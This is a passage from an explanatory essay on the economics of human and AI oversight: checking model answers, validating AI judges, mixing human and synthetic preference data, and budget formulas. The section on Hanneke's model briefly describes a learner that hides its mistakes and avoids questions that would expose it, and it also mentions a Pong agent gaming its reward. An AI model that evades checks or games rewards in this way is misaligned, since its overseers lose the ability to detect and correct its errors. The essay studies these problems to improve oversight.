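The second experiment used the $17.50 answers. The 106 freelancers saw the model's answer and then did their research. Half also received a list of smaller questions from the model to help them check its answer. One task was to choose the right Lojban translation of an English sentence about crying at a funeral, and the list suggested looking up the two Lojban words on which the choice depended. That suggestion replaces a question that needs a Lojban speaker with one that needs only a dictionary. But the group with the lists was right 73% of the time, and the group without them 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the smaller questions would help a non-expert.

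The freelancers also became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. Offering some of the freelancers a $15 bonus per correct answer didn't prevent it.

Ten other people did the same research without seeing the model's answer and were right 73% of the time. Their answers were no more accurate, but they may be more useful. If their mistakes were independent of the model's, they would agree with it on about 62% of the questions, and the shared answer would be right 89% of the time. The user could then spend more money on the remaining 38%. People and models probably find some of the same questions hard, so the real gain would be smaller. But someone who has already seen the model's answer is likely to be a worse check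 on it than someone who hasn't.

These experiments used models from 2023 and didn't test a full debate. In earlier studies, judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. However, a real system is usually right, which makes it harder to improve on simply trusting it. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a method of this kind helped human judges more than consulting a modern AI system that argues for the answer it chooses.

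### Letting AI systems do the judging

Christiano and colleagues' reward model already did more than 99% of the judging in 2017, and AI systems now review most pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied. One could therefore object that reward models and AI judges keep human judgement from being the scarce input.

Checking an AI judge against people can also be fairly cheap. As with the mail filter, if people agree with the judge on all of 299 random outputs, the user can be 95% confident that the judge is wrong at most 1% of the time. The same 299 checks are enough whether the judge handles a thousand outputs or a billion, and at $17.50 each they cost about $5,200. So if the user only needs to know the average error rate, it is not a problem in itself that people review a shrinking share of the outputs.

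But the human answers have to be more accurate than the standard they are used to test. People who are right 74% of the time would misjudge about 78 of the 299 outputs. If even one error in a million would be a disaster, the user needs about three million checks, which would cost about $52 million.

The result also applies only to outputs like those in the sample, but a system in training keeps changing its behaviour to get higher scores. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the human comparisons at the start of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback throughout training.

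*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 89% of developers who use AI reviewers check whether the AI's comments on a pull request are valid. Its results don't support the claim that AI review solves the problems caused by the growing volume of code. AI judges can greatly reduce the number of human judgements needed, but the remaining human judgements are the basis for trusting the AI's.

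### Where the pricing model stops fitting

Turan's reviewer doesn't fit Hanneke's model, because the value of an answer depends on how many came before it. The model also requires answers to be true. A majority vote may not correct false answers if the voters have all seen the same AI answer and lean towards it.

There may also be no single correct rule for the system to learn. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. The pragmatic one labelled 87 of them safe, and the cautious one 45. A company's real reviewers could disagree in the same way, and the company would have to decide whose rule the system should learn.

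A deeper difference is that in AI oversight the learner may gain from a wrong answer, like the robot that hides the mess, whereas in Hanneke's model only the teacher can be unhelpful. If such a learner chooses the questions, it can avoid those that would expose it. Debate is meant to prevent this by having an opponent choose them.

The lower bounds still apply when answers can be false, because allowing false answers can't reduce the price of guaranteeing success. Only a new type of question can reduce the minimum price, and debate is an attempt to add one. For some outputs this may be the only option, because *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that people can judge difficult work badly even with perfect information and plenty of time. In those cases a correct judgement effectively has an infinite price, so a larger budget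 for the same type of question won't help.

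## Dividing a fixed budget between human and machine answers

When correct human judgments are expensive, a developer can buy a few of them, many cheap judgments from an AI model, or some of each. The best choice depends heavily on the budget.

### What $100 to $13,000 can buy

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared these options at equal cost in *Human or Synthetic?*. They started with Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, which are *base models* that can continue a text but haven't yet learned to follow instructions. They trained each one either to give helpful answers or to summarise Reddit posts. The training data was a set of *preference pairs*, each containing two responses to the same prompt and a record of which is better. The models first learned to imitate the better responses, then to favour them over the worse ones.

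A human pair cost $1.30. For a *synthetic* pair, a small AI model wrote the prompt and both responses, and a larger one compared the responses 32 times and took the majority verdict. Each synthetic pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries. For $100, a developer could buy 76 human pairs or about 9,800 synthetic pairs for helpfulness. Even with an AI judge, judging all the helpfulness conversations cost $1,053, while writing them cost about $16.

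Banerjee and colleagues tested both sources at budgets from $100 to $1,000. They also tested human data at $13,000, which buys 10,000 pairs. Another AI model then compared each trained model's responses with reference responses. A model's *win rate* is the share of these comparisons that it wins.

Most of the benefit of synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars spent, or the first $100 for summaries. After that, win rates levelled off or fell. Olmo's win rate for helpfulness dropped from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget rose to $1,000.

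Human data barely improved most models at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, HelpSteer3, the best human source for helpfulness, raised Llama and Qwen above their best synthetic results, but it did not do so for Olmo. For summaries, human data never matched synthetic data on any of the three models. Llama reached 59% with $13,000 of human data and 72% with synthetic data that cost at most $1,000.

Small amounts of human data even made Qwen worse at summaries:

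| Human pairs | Cost | Qwen's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small training set damages a skill the model already has, and that improving the skill takes more data. Olmo and Llama could hardly summarise at the start, so they had little skill to damage.

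### Why the mixtures failed

Banerjee and colleagues also divided $13,000 between the two sources, spending 95% to 99% of it on human pairs. The average result was almost always below that of the better single source, and sometimes below both. Llama's win rate for summaries was between 52% and 56% for every mixture.

This is odd because the mixture with 99% of the budget spent on human data contained 9,900 of the 10,000 human pairs and still did worse than human pairs alone. In Hanneke's model, extra answers can't hurt, because the learner can ignore them. The result is evidence against pooling the two sources in one training run, but not against every way of combining them.

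*A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (2024) reports that, with 5,000 training examples for fact-checking or answering questions, replacing just 125 synthetic examples with human ones reliably improved the results. At Banerjee and colleagues' prices for helpfulness, the resulting mixture would cost about $212, with 77% of the money going to human data. Banerjee and colleagues tested no split with a human share below 95%, so their experiment doesn't rule out such a mixture.

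### How far the result can be trusted

Banerjee and colleagues estimated the human price from one earlier dataset, for which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers from AI models. They divided its labour cost of at least $60,000 by the number of samples. Prices between $1.00 and $1.60 gave the same conclusions. The price would have to fall to 4 cents for 10,000 human pairs to cost as little as $400 of synthetic data. For summaries, even free human pairs wouldn't have helped, since 10,000 of them produced worse models than the synthetic data did.

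Using an AI judge is a more serious weakness. Two of the paper's authors checked the judge on 50 comparisons per task. It agreed with them on 72% and 76% of the helpfulness comparisons, while they agreed with each other on 80%. For summaries, it agreed with them on 78% and 66%, and they agreed with each other on 60%. The judge therefore matched the authors' choices about as well as a person did, but with only 50 comparisons, each figure could be off by more than ten points. The model that labelled the synthetic pairs agreed with its own majority verdict about 90% of the time, which doesn't show that people would agree with it.

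The judge's instructions may also have put human data at a disadvantage for summaries. The judge had to reject repetitive or overlong summaries before considering what they covered. Models trained on human summaries wrote 213 tokens (short pieces of text) on average, compared with 92 for models trained on synthetic ones. Some of the models trained on human summaries may therefore have lost because of length or repetition rather than content.

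Each result is the average of two runs with different samples. The curves had nearly the same shape both times, so the large gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, but two runs are weak evidence for differences of two or three points. The helpfulness experiments included no human budgets between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data could have caught up anywhere in that range.

One human source, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, was poor. It infers preferences from Reddit scores, which are also higher for jokes and early comments. Even after Banerjee and colleagues filtered the data, every model trained on it did worse than before that training. If they had used no other human source, human data would have looked worthless for helpfulness.

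The trained models and the model that generated the synthetic data were all small. A stronger generator or labeller could raise the level at which synthetic data stops helping.

### A second teacher with a different target

One way to interpret the plateau is to treat the labelling model as a second teacher with its own target. The learner can identify that target exactly from cheap questions, but can't learn from them where it differs from the target the developer wants. Banerjee and colleagues don't describe it this way, though they suggest that the limit comes from the quality of the synthetic data rather than the budget.

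In the mailbox example, suppose the woman wants alerts 300 and above, and charges $1.30 per label. An AI model charges a cent per label, but answers as if her cutoff were 380. The program finds the model's cutoff with eleven of the model's labels. It then misjudges 80 of the 1,024 alerts, or 7.8%, and more labels from the model can't reduce this error. The table compares it with the largest possible error after a binary search with the woman's own labels.

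| Budget | Her labels | Largest error with her labels | Error with the model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.11 | 0 | 50% | 7.8% |
| $2.60 | 2 | 12.5% | 7.8% |
| $3.90 | 3 | 6.3% | 7.8% |
| $14.30 | 11 | 0% | 7.8% |

Pooling the labels doesn't solve the problem. The woman wants alert 350 and the model rejects it, so no cutoff fits both answers, and a majority vote would favor the cheap labels. But if the program knows that the two cutoffs are at most 100 apart, it can find the model's cutoff for 11 cents, which leaves 201 possible cutoffs for the woman. Eight of her labels are then enough to find hers, for a total of $10.51 instead of $14.30.

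This interpretation fits the helpfulness results for Llama and Qwen. Human data took the same models past the plateau, so their capacity can't have caused it. The interpretation also fits the Reddit scores, which come from another teacher. It doesn't explain why Olmo got worse with more synthetic data, which looks more like overtraining.

*Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2015) studies a learner with two such teachers, for example an expensive physician and a cheaper medical resident who is sometimes wrong. The learner tries to predict where the two will differ so that it can save the physician's time for those cases. The method assumes that some rule available to the learner predicts these differences perfectly. *Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler* (Chen, 2022) removes that assumption, and its method doesn't require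 knowing the cheaper teacher's accuracy beforehand.

### How often to ask a person

Combining human and machine answers is easier when the developer only wants to measure an average, such as the share of an AI system's replies that people would accept. The AI model rates every reply, and a person rates a random sample of them. The developer then uses the differences between the human and model ratings in the sample to correct the model's average. This removes the model's bias, however large, but a less accurate model makes the estimate less precise.

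Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out what share of the replies the person should rate:

share = √[ (*c* / *C*) × *E* / (*V* − *E*) ],

where *c* is the price of a model's answer, *C* is the price of a person's answer, *E* is the average squared difference between the two, and *V* is the variance of the human answers.

Suppose people accept half the replies, so that *V* = 0.25 with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. If the model disagrees with people 10% of the time, *E* = 0.10. If a model rating costs 1 cent and a human rating costs $1.30, people should rate about 7% of the replies. A budget of $1,000 then pays for 9,700 model ratings and about 690 human ones, and the resulting estimate is as precise as one from just over $2,000 of human ratings alone.

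If *E* is at least *V* × *C*/(*C* + *c*), the person should rate everything. At these prices, *E* reaches that threshold when the model is wrong about 24.8% of the time, so a model that is right on three-quarters of such questions is no use to this method, even at a cent per answer.

If the model's reliability varies between replies, the person should rate more of the replies it tends to get wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the chance of asking the person to rate a reply should rise with the square root of the model's expected squared error on that reply, and that the person should rate every reply whose expected error is above a certain level. The developer has to estimate these errors first.

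### The square-root rule for several questions

Developers often need several averages from one budget, and the model may predict some of them much better than others. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, adapt a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. The number of human answers to buy for question *q* is proportional to

√(*w* × *A* / *c*),

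where *w* is the importance of the question and *c* is now the price of a human answer to it. *A* is the variance left in the human answers after the developer has made the best use of the model's predictions. To get this, Ye and colleagues multiply the predictions by a weight between 0 and 1, so that even a mediocre model can help. With a weight of one half, a model that is wrong a quarter of the time, equally often in both directions, reduces the variance from 0.25 to about 0.19.

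Suppose a company wants to know how often its AI assistant solves customers' problems and how often it breaks a legal rule. Customers charge $1 per answer, and the model predicts their answers badly, so *A* = 0.16. Lawyers charge $4 per answer, and the model predicts their answers well, so *A* = 0.01. If both questions matter equally, the square roots of *A* divided by price are 0.4 and 0.05, so the company should buy eight customer answers for every lawyer answer. The table shows three ways to spend $600.

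| Way of dividing $600 | Customers' answers | Lawyers' answers | Sum of expected squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root rule | 400 | 50 | 0.00060 |
| Equal money | 300 | 75 | 0.00067 |
| Equal numbers | 120 | 120 | 0.00142 |

With equal numbers of answers to each question, the company would have to spend about $1,420 to match the square-root rule. But if the customers charged $4 and the lawyers $1, the rule would reduce the error by only about 5% compared with equal numbers, because the question that needs more answers would also cost more.

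The company doesn't know *A* before asking anyone, so in Ye and colleagues' online version it starts with three human answers per question and estimates *A* from them. It then buys each new answer for the question with the largest reduction in error per dollar, *wA*/(*cn*²), where *n* is the number of answers that question already has. When a question has few answers, the method raises its estimate of *A* in case the first answers agreed by luck.

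In simulations with 100 questions, this method matched the accuracy of equal allocation with up to 22.7% fewer human answers. On a real survey of 68 questions, the reduction was at most 4.5%. For 21 of those questions, the AI model predicted the same answer for every respondent, so its predictions were useless there. With fewer than about 1,650 answers in total, equal allocation was more accurate, largely because the method collected too few answers to some yes-or-no questions that looked settled from their early answers. A company with a small budget and similar questions may as well divide the budget equally among them.

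### Learning which expert to ask

A developer may also want to send each item to the right expert from a group that includes both people and models. Training a program to do this usually means asking every expert about every training item. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) ask at most one expert per training item. Their method picks an expert at random, then checks how much the remaining candidate rules disagree about that expert. If the rules hardly disagree, it usually skips the question.

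If some candidate rule fits perfectly, the number of queries grows roughly with the square root of the number of training items, so four times as many items need about twice as many queries. On ten datasets, the program was about as accurate as one trained with every expert's answers. It used 35% to 40% of the queries when there were two experts, and less than 30% when there were more. Part of this reduction is automatic, since asking one of two experts already halves the number of queries.

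The experts in these tests were simulated, and each was always right about one class of items and guessed on the rest. The correct labels were known from the start, so the method reduces the number of queries needed to learn what each expert is good at, but not the cost of finding the correct labels. It also counts queries rather than dollars. If a person costs $1.30 per query and a model costs one cent, choosing between them at random would spend most of the money on the person.

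### Demonstrations first, then preferences

The human part of the budget can also pay for different kinds of answer. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) divided budgets of up to 20,000 examples between written demonstrations of good responses and preference pairs. Earlier estimates put the price of a demonstration written by a person at $0.50 to $1.00 and the price of a human preference label at $0.67.

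Raghavendra and colleagues found that with fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. Above that, the best share of the budget to spend on preferences grew with the number of examples. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter of them demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with three-quarters demonstrations. But using no demonstrations worked badly, especially for school mathematics, where the base model often gave an answer without any working. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations before preferences raised the results on such tasks by 15% to 20%. This pattern held for most of the price ratios they tried, though their models were small, with fewer than ten billion parameters.

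### Spending the budget step by step

Together, these results suggest the following procedure:

1. Decide whose judgement counts, and reserve money for those people to test the result. At $1.30 each, 300 comparisons cost $390 and measure a win rate to within about six points.
2. Run a pilot study as described earlier, and include 100 or so randomly chosen questions that both the people and the model answer. Note how often the two disagree, and on what kinds of item.
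3. If the aim is to measure averages, use the formulas above to decide how often to ask a person and about what.
4. If the aim is to train a model, start with some demonstrations, then buy synthetic pairs in batches that double the total each time, for example to $50, $100, $200 and $400. Retrain and test after each batch.
5. When a doubling no longer helps, buy human answers for the kinds of item on which people and the model disagreed. Keep the version trained on them only if it does better in the human test.
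6. If the budget covers thousands of human pairs, check the quality of the source, then train a version on human data alone and compare it with the others.

Having people test every batch could cost more than the synthetic data, so an AI judge can do the intermediate tests. The judge should be a different model from the one that labelled the training data, and people should still compare the last two or three versions.

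Two signs suggest that the labelling model's cheaper answers have stopped helping. The first is that the labelling model rates each new version of the trained model more highly but people don't, which means training is still bringing it closer to the labelling model's judgments but not to people's. The second is that most of the remaining mistakes are on items where people and the labelling model disagree.

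Banerjee and colleagues also found a warning sign that is very easy to check, the share of responses that stop in the middle of their last sentence. This share rose from 5.5% to 17.5% when Olmo's win rate for helpfulness fell by eight points. They recommend running a full test when the share rises sharply. A steady share doesn't show that more training is safe, and the check doesn't work for models trained on the human summaries, because many of those summaries have no final full stop.
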